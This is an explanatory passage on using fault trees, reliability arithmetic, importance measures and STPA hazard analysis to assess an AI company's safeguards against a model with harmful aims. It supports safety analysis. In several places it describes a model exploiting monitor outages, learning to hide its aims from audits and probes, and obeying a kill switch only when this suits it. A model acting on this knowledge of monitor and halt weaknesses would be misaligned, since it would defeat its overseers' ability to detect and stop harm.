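The calculations so far assume that the order of failures doesn't matter and that each block fails and recovers independently of the others. DIN's *Reliability block diagrams*, the German standards body's overview of the international standard, states both assumptions and notes that fault trees have similar restrictions. The standard's previous edition, IEC's *Analysis techniques for dependability* (2006), was mainly for systems without repair. The current edition also covers repaired parts and dynamic diagrams, in which one block's state can affect another's.

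In the example plan, the effect of a grader failure depends on when it happens. If the grader (G) is wrong from the start, it undermines training, tests and monitoring. If a faulty update breaks it after release, only monitoring is affected, because training and testing are already complete. A single G block treats the later failure as if it had been present from the start. The analyst can fix this by splitting G into two events, one for failure before release and one for failure after.

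Time matters because some safeguards act once and others have to keep working. Ahmed and colleagues distinguish availability, the probability that a part works at a given moment, from reliability, the probability that it works without failure over a whole period. Suppose the monitor is down for seven hours every month. Its availability is about 99%, which is the right figure if a harmful act happens at a random moment. But a model that can detect outages could wait for one, so the monitor provides almost no protection against it. The right figure for that model is reliability, which is zero over a year because the monitor goes down every month.

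A safeguard that people rarely use can be broken for months before anyone notices. To account for this, NTNU averages the probability of failure over the time between tests. If the halt has a 2% chance of breaking each month and the company runs a drill every six months, the probability that it is broken rises from zero to about 12% just before the drill, and averages about 6%. Monthly drills would lower the average to 1%, provided each drill reveals any fault and the company fixes it promptly.

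Working once may not be enough either. In NTNU's example, a fire pump has a 2% chance of not starting and a 1% chance of failing in each hour it runs, so its total chance of failure during a three-hour fire is about 5%. Similarly, a halt has to stop the model and keep it stopped until the company has fixed the problem.

A Markov model can represent such effects. It lists the states a system can be in, such as "monitor working" and "monitor under repair", and gives the probabilities of moving between them. DIN also mentions simulation and Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place as events occur. These methods require more data than a static diagram, so they make sense only where order or timing could change a decision.

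Static blocks also can't show safeguards that weaken one another. By the parallel formula, adding a block in parallel never makes a plan less reliable. But if a company adds a second reviewer and both become less careful because they rely on each other, the two may miss more problems than one reviewer would alone. Suppose a lone reviewer misses 10% of problems, but each of two reviewers misses 40%. Even if their errors are independent, together they miss 16%. Sah and Stiglitz note that people's error rates generally depend on the organization's structure, though they leave this out of their main model.

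Training can weaken an audit in a similar way. If the company retrains a model until the audit finds nothing, the model may have learned to hide its harmful aims rather than lose them, as in the experiments where models learned to evade a fixed probe. The analyst can represent this by drawing one diagram for a company that uses audit results in training and another for a company that does not, and giving I a higher failure probability in the first.

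## Putting probabilities on the tree

An analyst who gives every basic event a probability can calculate the probability of the top event and see which safeguard most needs work. The arithmetic is easy, but finding defensible probabilities is much harder, and people disagree about whether the results mean anything for AI.

### What each figure means

All the figures for the example plan are invented.

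| Event | Probability | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | Training leaves the model with harmful aims |
| B | 0.2 | The tests miss the aims, given that the model has them |
| I | 0.3 | The audit misses the aims, given that the model has them and passed the tests |
| M | 0.1 | The monitor fails to flag the harmful act, given that the model got past both checks |
| H | 0.05 | The halt comes too late, given that the monitor flagged the act |

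Every figure after the first is conditional. B means that a fifth of the models with harmful aims would pass the tests, not a fifth of all the models the company builds. On these figures, nine models in ten have no harmful aims for the tests to miss, so a long record of harmless releases is weak evidence about B.

Conditional figures also take care of dependence between safeguards. The probability that A, B and I all happen is always

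P(A) × P(B given A) × P(I given A and B),

whether or not the events are independent. Suppose the auditors miss 10% of flawed models in general but 30% of those that have already passed the tests. The right figure for I is then 0.3, and an analyst who used 0.1 would get a third of the correct total.

M is probably the hardest figure to estimate. The company can stage harmful acts and count how many the monitor flags, but these may be much easier to spot than the acts of a model that has already fooled two checks. If the monitor misses half of such a model's acts instead of a tenth, the probability of the top event rises from the 0.00087 calculated below to 0.0032.

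### Calculating the total

Nobody stops the act if the monitor stays silent, or if it raises a flag and the halt comes too late. The probability of that is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. For the whole tree,

P(Top) = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.145 = 0.00087,

or about 1 in 1,150 for one release over twelve months.

Most software estimates the probability of the top event by adding up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. Here {A, B, I, M} has a probability of 0.0006 and {A, B, I, H} has 0.0003, so the estimate is 0.0009. This is slightly too high because it counts twice the cases in which the monitor is silent and the halt would have been late anyway. Stamatelatos and colleagues call this the rare event approximation and consider it accurate when the basic events have probabilities below 0.1. With larger probabilities, the sum can be badly wrong and even exceed 1, as it would for two events with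 a probability of 0.6 each.

Now suppose the shared grader is blind to the harmful behaviour with probability 0.02. A, B, I and M keep their figures but cover only failures with other causes. If the audit doesn't use the grader, a blind grader leaves the audit as the only working defence, and the total is

0.3 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.145) = 0.0069.

If the audit uses the grader too, the total is

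0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00087 = 0.0209.

The next table compares these with two other versions of the plan from the cut set analysis. The figures for the version with event D use an assumed probability of 0.05 that the manager ignores warnings and alarms.

| Version of the plan | Smallest cut set | P(Top) |
|---|---|---|
| As first drawn | {A, B, I, M} and {A, B, I, H} | 0.00087 |
| Training, tests and monitor share a grader | {G, I} | 0.0069 |
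| The same, but a blind grader doesn't cause harmful aims | {A, G, I} | 0.0015 |
| The audit uses the grader as well | {G} | 0.0209 |
| No shared grader, but one manager can ignore both warnings and alarms | {A, D} | 0.0058 |

G is the least likely event in the plan, yet in the fourth version it makes the total 24 times as high as in the first.

### Which event to work on

Importance measures rank the events in a tree by their effect on the total. Three common ones are:

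- **Birnbaum importance**, the probability of the top event if the given event is certain to happen, minus its probability if the event is certain not to happen.
- **Fussell-Vesely importance**, the share of the total that comes from minimal cut sets containing the event.
- **Risk achievement worth**, the increase in the total if the event is certain to happen. Analysts often express it as a ratio, as the table below does.

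In the version where everything relies on the grader, G's Birnbaum importance is 1 − 0.00087 = 0.999. Its Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.02/0.0209, or 96%, and its risk achievement worth is 1/0.0209, or 48.

| Event | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.999 | 96% | 48 |
| A | 0.0085 | 4% | 1.4 |
| B | 0.0043 | 4% | 1.2 |
| I | 0.0028 | 4% | 1.1 |
| M | 0.0056 | 3% | 1.2 |
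| H | 0.0053 | 1% | 1.2 |

Fussell-Vesely importance shows roughly how much the total probability of failure would fall if the company eliminated an event, which helps in deciding what to improve. To decide what to protect, the company can use risk achievement worth, which shows how much the total would rise if a safeguard stopped working. Birnbaum importance measures how much the total depends on an event, regardless of how likely the event is.

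In the plan as first drawn, halving B halves the total. Once everything relies on the grader, halving B by making the tests twice as good lowers the total by only about 2%, from 0.0209 to 0.0204, while halving G lowers it by about 48%, to 0.0109.

Taking the grader out of the audit lowers the total by 67%, a larger reduction than halving G would give. To get the same reduction by improving the grader, the company would have to lower G from 0.02 to 0.006.

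Such lopsided results are common. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the top event's probability. The events' importances also tended to fall into groups that differed by factors of ten or more, so the ranking rarely depended on precise data.

### Shared causes that nobody has named

The beta-factor model makes an allowance for shared causes that the analyst hasn't found. Beta (β) is the fraction of a part's failures that come from a cause affecting all the similar parts at once. If n parts each fail with probability p, the probability that they all fail is approximately

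βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide.

Suppose a company has several reviews, each of which misses a serious problem with probability 0.1. If a fifth of that probability comes from causes that make all the reviews miss the problem together, β is 0.2.

| Number of reviews | All miss, if independent | All miss, if β = 0.2 |
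|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0205 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0200 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0200 |

Adding more reviews after the third barely helps, because the probability that all of them miss can't fall below βp = 0.02. Making the three reviews less alike helps much more. If they shared only a twentieth of their misses, the probability that all three miss would be 0.006.

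Even a small β matters when the parts are very reliable. In an example by Stamatelatos and colleagues, three components each fail one time in 1,000. If 1% of those failures have a common cause, the three fail together 10,000 times as often as they would if they were independent.

Beta should cover only the shared causes of failure that the rest of the tree leaves out. If G is already an event in the tree, the analyst should not count the grader again in β. Similarly, if the estimate for I comes from models that passed the tests, it already includes the effect of whatever the tests and the audit have in common.

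There are no standard values of β for AI safeguards, but a fifth is a plausible guess. In Kohli's experiment, the questions that all nine AI judges got wrong made up 18% of the best judge's errors. Many other mistakes were shared by some of the judges but not all. The beta-factor model cannot represent these because it assumes that a shared cause affects every part. More complex versions have separate factors for groups of different sizes, but they need more data.

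### NASA's low estimate for Apollo

All the figures so far have been invented. With real figures, people have to decide whether to believe the result. NASA once responded to an unwelcome one by abandoning the calculations.

According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, NASA estimated early in the Apollo project how likely it was that astronauts would reach the moon and return safely. The probability was unacceptably low, which discouraged the agency from quantifying risk further. It relied instead on qualitative methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which analysts take one part at a time and work out how it can fail and what would follow. NASA began to return to fault trees and probabilistic risk assessment only after the space shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986.

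The estimate may well have been too pessimistic. Six of the seven crews that set out to land on the moon did so, and all seven came home. But Stamatelatos and colleagues describe it only as a calculation "of some sort", so it is hard to tell whether the method was flawed or the risk really was high. A poor estimate would have been a reason to get better data, but NASA dropped quantification altogether and lost a way to compare the causes of failure. The qualitative method it kept doesn't show how the causes combine, and Stamatelatos and colleagues think a combination of likely, nearly harmless events is often more dangerous than a single rare one.

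NASA published the handbook to promote these methods, and Fussell-Vesely importance is partly named after the handbook's lead author, so the handbook isn't a neutral source. It also doesn't claim that better calculations would have prevented the Challenger accident. Still, the episode shows that an organization's reaction to an estimate can depend on whether it likes the result. An AI company faces the opposite temptation, to adjust its inputs until the total looks acceptable.

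### Carlsmith's estimate and the multiple-stage dispute

The best-known attempt to assign probabilities to a chain of AI events is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith divided the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. In fault tree terms, the premises are six events under one AND gate.

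| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can feasibly build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth | 65% |
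| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | |

The first four figures multiply to 13.5%. Carlsmith's total was about 5%, so the last two premises must have a joint probability of roughly 37%. In May 2022 he raised the total to over 10%.

Critics of such estimates say that multiplying the probabilities of many stages tends to give answers that are too low. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". Carlsmith himself discusses three versions of the problem.

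One problem is that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Someone who expects AI to be easy to align, and then learns that it is not, should probably revise several other beliefs as well. If they don't, they will underestimate the probability of the later premises.

The number of stages can also affect the estimate, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. Suppose six premises each have a true conditional probability of 0.98, so their product is about 0.89. A forecaster who is unwilling to go above 0.9, and so gives each premise only 0.9, will get 0.53.

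Finally, the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. For instance, a developer might accidentally release a dangerous system that nobody found attractive to deploy. Carlsmith accepts this point and describes his estimate as a lower bound, even for catastrophes of the kind he considers.

He replies to the other two that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen. A bias in one method also doesn't prove that another method is better, and some outcomes do require many conditions. As a partial check, he restated the argument with fewer premises, and also as a case that things will go well, then made his probabilities consistent across the versions. This can reveal a contradiction, but it can't remove a bias that affects all the versions.

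In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) assigned 85%, 95% and 95% to the three premises of the shorter version of the argument. Their product is 77%, compared with Carlsmith's estimate of about 5%, so multiplying probabilities doesn't always give a low answer. Soares thought even 77% was a little low, partly because of the multiple-stage problem, but attributed the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's mainly to disagreements about AI itself.

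*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects to the structure of Carlsmith's argument, which asks how to avoid a catastrophe instead of how to reach a state in which one is very unlikely. The review suggests that this may bias readers towards low estimates. If a catastrophe requires ten things to go wrong, each with a conditional probability of 0.8, the tree has an AND gate and the probability of catastrophe is 0.11. If safety requires ten things to go right, each with a conditional probability of 0.8, any one failure is enough for a catastrophe, so the tree has an OR gate and the probability is 0.89. Both calculations are valid, and the analyst has to find out which one matches the real situation.

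In an alignment plan, this bias makes the company's plan look safer than it is. Suppose the company adds four weak safeguards to the example plan and argues that each must work at least half the time. The calculated risk falls by a factor of 16, from 0.00087 to 0.00005. But if a model that can get past the original safeguards can nearly always get past the new ones, the new safeguards' conditional failure probabilities are close to 1 and the actual risk has hardly changed. A sceptical reader should ask for evidence of how each added safeguard performs against models that have already defeated the others.

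### Published methods for AI

Since then, researchers have tried to make such estimates more systematic. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as setting out the steps that lead from a source of risk to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. It finds that most existing work on AI does these two tasks separately. Published estimates also tend to neglect dependencies between events, and many measure only what a model can do, which is an input to a risk estimate and not a risk in itself.

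Jackson and colleagues describe three more complete methods. Developers of each method are among the coauthors, so the paper partly describes its authors' own work.

A *scenario-based* method, developed by a team led by Malcolm Murray, breaks selected scenarios into how often someone tries, how likely each step is to succeed and how much harm results. The team starts with historical data on the risk without AI. Experts then estimate how much AI changes each figure, using the AI's scores on relevant tests as a guide. A computer draws values from the experts' ranges many times to produce a range for the total damage. When the team applied the method to cyberattacks, they found that AI increases the risk in every type studied, sometimes by adding new abilities and sometimes by making attacks faster or opening them to less skilled people.

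A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of events with arrows from causes to effects, in which a cause can make an effect more likely without making it certain. In the fault tree, a blind grader always makes training, the tests and the monitor fail. In a Bayesian network, a blind grader might give the model harmful aims half the time and make the tests and the monitor each miss the problem 90% of the time. With those numbers, and an audit that doesn't use the grader, the total probability is 0.0033 instead of 0.0069.

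This flexibility requires more probabilities. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight, one for each combination of causes, and an event with ten needs 1,024. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they are a poor fit for modeling attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

A *banded* method gives a range instead of a single figure. In Wisakanto and colleagues' adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment to AI, assessors work through a list of hazards and the paths from each one to harm, and record their assumptions and uncertainties. If each band covers a factor of ten, the first three totals for the grader fall into different bands: 0.00087 is between 0.0001 and 0.001, 0.0069 is between 0.001 and 0.01, and 0.0209 is between 0.01 and 0.1. Bands would be enough to distinguish these versions of the plan, although a slightly higher estimate for the first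 version would put it in the same band as the second.

None of these methods solves the validation problem. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes in these models have not happened. As Jackson and colleagues point out, waiting for the outcomes that would validate a model defeats its purpose. A series of releases without a disaster would be only weak evidence that a model is right. If a company used the plan with a failure probability of 0.0209 for 30 releases, and the outcomes were independent, it would have a 53% chance of seeing no disaster.

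Some parts of a model are easier to check. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing individual estimates with randomized trials, such as trials of how much an AI helps novice hackers. For the example plan, researchers could give new AI models hidden aims, predict how many will pass the tests, and count how many do. This would check B but not A, because the researchers would have put the aims there themselves. A similar exercise could check I.

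Experts can supply missing figures, but few people understand both AI and the field in which the harm would occur. Some researchers have used language models to imitate experts, and the models' estimates often agree with people's. Jackson and colleagues find this promising but warn that it is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks they describe. More capable systems might also recognize that they are taking part in an assessment.

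### Ranges and sensitivity tests

A single total such as 0.00087 looks more certain than it is, so the analyst should also report a range. Reliability engineers often describe uncertainty with an error factor. An error factor of 3 means the analyst is 90% confident that the true value lies between a third of the middle estimate and three times it.

NASA's risk assessment of the space shuttle used much wider ranges for some parts. Stamatelatos and colleagues reproduce some of the underlying data, which include no failures for one kind of safety disk. The analysts still assigned the disk a failure rate, but with an error factor of 15.

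The total for the example plan, as first drawn, is the product of A, B, I and the 0.145 chance that nobody stops the act. Suppose each of the four has an error factor of 3. If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel. If they also follow a lognormal distribution, which is the usual assumption and is symmetrical on a scale of multiples, the product has an error factor of 9. The total then ranges from about 0.0001 to 0.008, with a mean of about 0.002, more than twice the original figure.

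But the errors may not be independent. An analyst who is too optimistic about the tests is probably too optimistic about the audit. If all four factors were three times too low, the true total would be 81 times the estimate, or 0.07. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models treat their inputs as independent. Modelling the dependencies is laborious, because five inputs have 10 pairs and ten have 45. They take this as a reason to keep models small, and many of the experts at their workshop doubted that more detail was worthwhile with such poor data.

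A sensitivity test changes one input at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. For human errors, Stamatelatos and colleagues describe starting with a deliberately high figure and investigating further only if the total changes much. Suppose H is 0.5 instead of 0.05. In the plan that relies entirely on the grader, the total rises only from 0.0209 to 0.0232, so halt drills can wait. In the plan as first drawn, the total almost quadruples, to 0.0033, so the drills become worth running once the company no longer relies entirely on the grader.

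The same approach can test a recommendation. In the version that relies entirely on the grader, halving G helps more than halving B as long as G is more likely than the combination of failures that defeats the plan without it. That combination has a probability of 0.00087, so the estimate of G could be 20 times too high and the company should still work on the grader first. The recommendation also holds if any two of the other four factors are three times too low. If three of them are, the combination's probability rises to 0.023, which is higher than G, and the recommendation is wrong. This test is more useful to a manager than the total because it shows how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the decision.

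Uncertain gates need the same treatment as uncertain probabilities. Using an OR gate between the tests and the audit would raise the original total from 0.00087 to 0.0064, a larger increase than tripling any one probability would cause.

The accuracy an estimate needs depends on its use. Jackson and colleagues suggest that lower bounds or rough directions may be good enough for choosing between improvements. Deciding whether a system is safe enough to release calls for cautious assumptions and upper bounds. A tree that leaves out some routes to harm can't provide an upper bound on the total probability of harm.

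### Using the cut sets without numbers

Whatever the probabilities are, a plan fails at least as often as any one of its minimal cut sets occurs. If {G} is a cut set, a company that claims a risk below one in 1,000 has to show that the grader is blind less than one time in 1,000.

To be 95% confident of that, the company would need about 3,000 independent trials without a miss. Repeating one kind of harmful behaviour 3,000 times would not count, because a grader that recognizes it once will usually recognize it again.

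The cut sets also show that some changes can only help. Taking the grader out of the audit lowers the total by G × (1 − I), which is never negative. The company can see that this is an improvement without knowing G or I, provided the new audit is as good as the old one in other respects.

A company or regulator can also set rules about cut sets directly, for example that no single event may be enough to cause serious harm. Touzet and colleagues looked at five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine firm requirements for unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. A ban on single points of failure would be one such firm requirement, but it is only a minimum because, like the probabilities, it covers only harm from failures in the tree.

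Cut sets alone don't show which of two weaknesses of the same size to fix first. A company with both a shared grader and a stubborn manager may have {G, I} and {A, D} among its cut sets but only enough money to fix one this year. With the figures used here, the first has a probability of 0.006 and the second 0.005. That difference is far too small to rely on, so the company might as well start with whichever is cheaper to fix.

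## Looking for hazards in which nothing has broken

The minimal cut sets of the example plan list things that go wrong, such as harmful aims, missed warnings or a late halt. But a plan can also fail while every part works as designed. Suppose the monitor flags a harmful act within a minute. The company's rules require operators to check the alarm with the customer and get two managers' approval before they halt the model, and allow 30 minutes for this. The operators take 25 minutes, but the model needs only ten to do the damage.

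The problem is how the monitor, the stop command and the operators' conduct fit together. Nobody compared the time the rules allow with the time a harmful act takes. An investigator who checked each one separately would find nothing wrong.

The safety researcher Nancy Leveson built a theory of accidents around cases like this. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces it to the early 2000s. Fault trees and similar methods treated accidents as chains of broken parts and human errors, which worked less well once engineers began to use software widely. Software doesn't wear out, but it can cause an accident by doing exactly what its code specifies in a situation nobody foresaw. In Leveson's theory, accidents happen when the people, machines and organizations controlling a system fail to keep it within safe limits. She and John Thomas then turned the theory into a method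 of hazard analysis called STPA.

Her objection to older methods has a stronger and a weaker version. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, summarize it as the claim that *most* accidents in complex, software-heavy systems start with unsafe interactions between working parts. The STPA Handbook, as quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), says only that accidents *can* start this way, as well as with a broken part. Even the weaker version matters here, because a company that looked only for broken safeguards would never question its 30-minute rule.

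### The four steps, applied to the halt

In the first step of STPA, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the example plan, the loss is harm on the scale of the top event. One hazard is that the model is carrying out a seriously harmful act and still has access to customers' systems. Another is that a hospital loses the model while depending on it. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the model must not keep its access once it begins a seriously harmful act".

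The second step in STPA is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands ("control actions") to whom and what information ("feedback") comes back.

```
Managers
   │  rules for halting       ▲  reports of alarms
   ▼                          │
Operators
   │  halt, restart           ▲  flags from the monitor
   ▼                          │
Model
   │  commands                ▲  results
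   ▼                          │
Customers' systems
```

Each controller acts on a picture of the thing it controls, known as its process model. The operators' picture comes entirely from the monitor's flags. If the monitor flags nothing, leaving the model running is a reasonable decision based on a false picture.

In the third step, analysts look for ways each command in the diagram could lead to a hazard. There are four kinds of unsafe control action.

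| Kind | The halt in the example plan | Is it in the fault tree? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Operators don't halt the model during a harmful act | Yes, through M or H |
| Unwarranted | Operators halt a model that is working normally while a hospital depends on it | No, because the harm doesn't come from harmful aims |
| Mistimed | Operators halt the model after it has done the damage | Yes, as H |
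| Wrong duration | Operators restart the model before they have fixed the problem, and it finishes the act | No, because H covers only the first stop |

The last kind applies only to continuous actions, as *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020) points out. Keeping the model stopped is a continuous action, unlike pressing a stop button, so the row belongs in the table.

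An analyst could add the early restart to the tree as another input to the OR gate that joins M and H. The unwarranted halt needs its own tree with a different top event, because an analyst working down from "serious harm from a deployed model with harmful aims" would not find it.

The fourth step is to work out why each unsafe action might happen, and these explanations are called loss scenarios. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes four places to look for causes, taken from later work by Thomas. For a late halt, the operators might have the right information but act on it too slowly, as with the 30-minute rule. Their information might be late because a real flag is waiting behind a hundred false ones. They might give the command promptly but send it to the wrong copy of the model. Or the command might stop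 the right copy after other software has already begun acting on its output.

Analysts then turn the scenarios into requirements, which *RL-STPA* (2026) counts as a fifth step. The company might decide that one operator can halt the model without approval and consult the managers afterwards. This would make unwarranted halts more likely, so the company would also need to ensure that hospitals can manage without the model for a while. Listing all four kinds of unsafe action in one table makes it easier to notice that fixing one can worsen another.

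### First applications to AI

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems that use machine learning: an early warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin dosing system for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Some of the hazards they found came from gaps between teams. For example, developers often train an image generator on data that another group collected earlier, and the two groups have no way to exchange feedback. Other hazards arose when retraining or wider use changed what a system could do while its safeguards stayed the same.

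They also found that an AI's place in the control structure can change. A sepsis alarm normally advises doctors, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm in effect controls the doctors. In the example plan, the monitor could likewise control the operators if they had to halt the model at every flag.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, studied a case closer to an alignment plan, in which a company uses an AI agent for internal research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. Other models and human auditors check the agent's work to keep it from leaking the company's secrets. Mylius took the scenario from a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.

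He finds all four kinds of unsafe action for the command to shut the agent down. The responsible team might not use it during a leak, might use it when there is no leak, might wait too long, or might keep the agent shut down after solving the problem. To explain why the team might wait, he describes a scenario in which the monitor and the shutdown command both work. The team notices an attempted leak, but the company is under competitive pressure to finish important research. The security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown, and the team wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough.

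Other scenarios in Mylius's analysis have technical causes, such as a software bug, or human ones, such as an auditor's misplaced trust. Mylius doesn't claim that STPA is better than other systematic methods, and these additions don't prove that it is, because the sketch he started from wasn't meant to be exhaustive.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) take a more general approach in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. (The lead author is Steve Barrett, not the Barrett of ASI-PATH.) They consider a simple loop in which people control a system that contains an AI, and list ways the AI could weaken each part of the loop. Analysts can use the list as prompts in the fourth step of STPA. One item is the difference in speed between people and AI. Barrett and colleagues expect this to make it especially hard to prevent commands with the wrong timing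 or duration. Another is that an AI can become so valuable that people depend on it.

One of their examples concerns a kill switch. The people in charge assume that the AI has the goals its designers intended, but it has others and obeys commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. This matters for the company in the example plan, which has to estimate H for a model with harmful aims because every minimal cut set that contains H also contains A. Drills with a cooperative model may show how fast the operators are, but not whether one with harmful aims would stop.

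Barrett and colleagues leave out systems with several AI agents, systems that improve themselves, and the managers and regulators above the people in the loop. They also leave open whether the approach would work for an AI much more capable than people. They suggest that if nobody can draw a control structure that would work for such a system, that may itself be a reason not to build it.

### Gaps in developers' public documents

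In the most detailed of these studies, Carlucci and colleagues asked whether methods from system safety could find risks that tests of a model miss. They studied an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it, where it might be able to change the company's own systems. They define loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

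They had no access to a real company, so they reconstructed a generic one from public sources, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reports on particular models, and laws such as California's Senate Bill 53. They gave this company realistic safeguards: monitoring, human review of code, restrictions on what the agent can run, and a process for handling incidents. Then they looked for the risks that remained.

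Carlucci and colleagues began with Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method for checking the description of a system before its details are settled. The description should identify who gives each command, what the command controls and what feedback comes back. They combined their sources into one such description, derived 21 control relationships from it and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

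The sources say a lot about monitoring and technical restrictions but less about who is in charge of them. Four important actions have no named person or team to carry them out:

- maintaining the rules on which sensitive resources the model may use
- assessing catastrophic risk and summarizing it every quarter
- pausing the model, restricting it or switching to an alternative when confidence in it drops
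- reporting incidents to the regulator

Senate Bill 53 requires the quarterly summaries and the incident reports, so outsiders might reasonably expect to know who is responsible for them. The technical restrictions have a similar gap. The sources describe the mechanism that blocks forbidden commands, but not who decides which commands to forbid. Reviewers check each change to the code, but nobody is explicitly assigned to check whether years of small exceptions have made the rules too loose.

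Carlucci and colleagues also point out that a senior safety officer can expand deployment by allowing temporary internal use of a model before its full audit, but the sources name nobody with the matching power to contract it. This gap may be narrower than it sounds, because their own table also gives the officer power to "authorise or restrict" deployment scope when making decisions about scaling. But clearly nobody is named as responsible for pulling back a model that is already in use.

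All of this concerns what companies publish, and a company may have assigned all of these tasks without saying so, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. But an outside analyst still can't use a safeguard of this kind in a fault tree with any confidence. If the example company's safety document said only that "the model can be halted", the analyst could not ask for a timed drill of the decision to halt it, because they would not know who makes that decision.

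### Delay and drift

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues drew a simple control structure with a safety team, a software engineer and the AI agent. The agent is also a controller because it changes the company's code. They identified seven control actions and 22 ways these could be unsafe.

The one they discuss most is the safety team's command to stop a copy of the agent, given after the agent has produced something harmful. The team might recognize the problem but be delayed by the company's decision procedure, or the warning might reach the team late. These delays are realistic. According to the sources they used, OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents has a review delay of about 30 minutes, and both OpenAI and Anthropic describe monitoring after a session ends, so a warning can arrive after reviewers have accepted the code.

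In some scenarios, one unsafe action leads to another. If the safety team stops a healthy agent, for example, other staff may trust the team less and resist the next stop command, even if it is necessary.

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), looks for trouble that builds up through ordinary work. Analysts describe the activities in a system, how each normally varies and how it affects the others. They then consider what happens if several activities are at the worse end of their acceptable range at once. Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities and found four patterns:

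| Pattern | How it develops |
|---|---|
| Correlated drift | Under pressure to work faster, staff gradually loosen permissions, monitoring and review together |
| Sudden mismatch | The company upgrades the model overnight, but the monitor's settings still fit the old one |
| AI-written baselines | The agent's code and tests become the standard for judging its later work |
| Anchored review | Reviewers read the agent's explanation with the code and check it against that explanation instead of judging it independently |

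Correlated drift matters most for a fault tree, because it reduces the independence that makes an AND gate valuable. Staff may have sensible reasons to remove a monitoring rule that has never caught anything, grant a trusted team one more exception, or keep the same number of reviewers while the agent writes more code. Over months, safeguards that once caught different problems may start to let the same ones through.

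Even if the safeguards remained independent, the effect could be large. Suppose that by the time the example company releases its next model, B, I, M and H have all doubled. The probability of the top event rises from 0.00087 to

0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.0067,

which is nearly eight times as high, although no safeguard looks broken.

These patterns are still hypotheses, since Carlucci and colleagues haven't confirmed that any of the hazards occur in practice. FRAM is meant for observing how people really work, but they had only descriptions of how people are supposed to work. They also discarded two candidate patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best, so it isn't suited to a model that deliberately works against its safeguards.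 The example plan's top event involves such a model, though drift among the staff could make its task easier.

### Putting an STPA finding in the tree

Carlucci and colleagues considered fault trees, event trees, and bow-tie diagrams, which combine the first two, but chose not to use them. They argue that these methods trace harm to failures of individual parts and so miss interactions between parts. They also argue that the methods assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

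The point about triggers applies better to event trees than to fault trees, whose basic events can be long-standing conditions.

The argument about interactions is stronger, but it applies more to how people often use fault trees than to what the trees can contain. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) distinguishes faults from failures. A relay that closes at the wrong moment because of a wrong signal hasn't failed, but its closing is still a fault and belongs in the tree. In the example plan, H is a delay and D is a manager's decision, and neither requires a broken part.

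We can add the 30-minute rule to the tree in the same way. Let T be the event that the monitor flags the act and operators follow the halt procedure correctly, but the act finishes before the procedure does. H now covers late halts with other causes, such as a broken stop command.

```
Top = A·B·I·(M + H + T)
    = A·B·I·M + A·B·I·H + A·B·I·T
```

The new minimal cut set is {A, B, I, T}. To quantify it, the analyst needs to know how long the procedure takes and how quickly a harmful act could happen. A drill that only records whether operators met the 30-minute limit would not reveal the problem, because the operators would pass.

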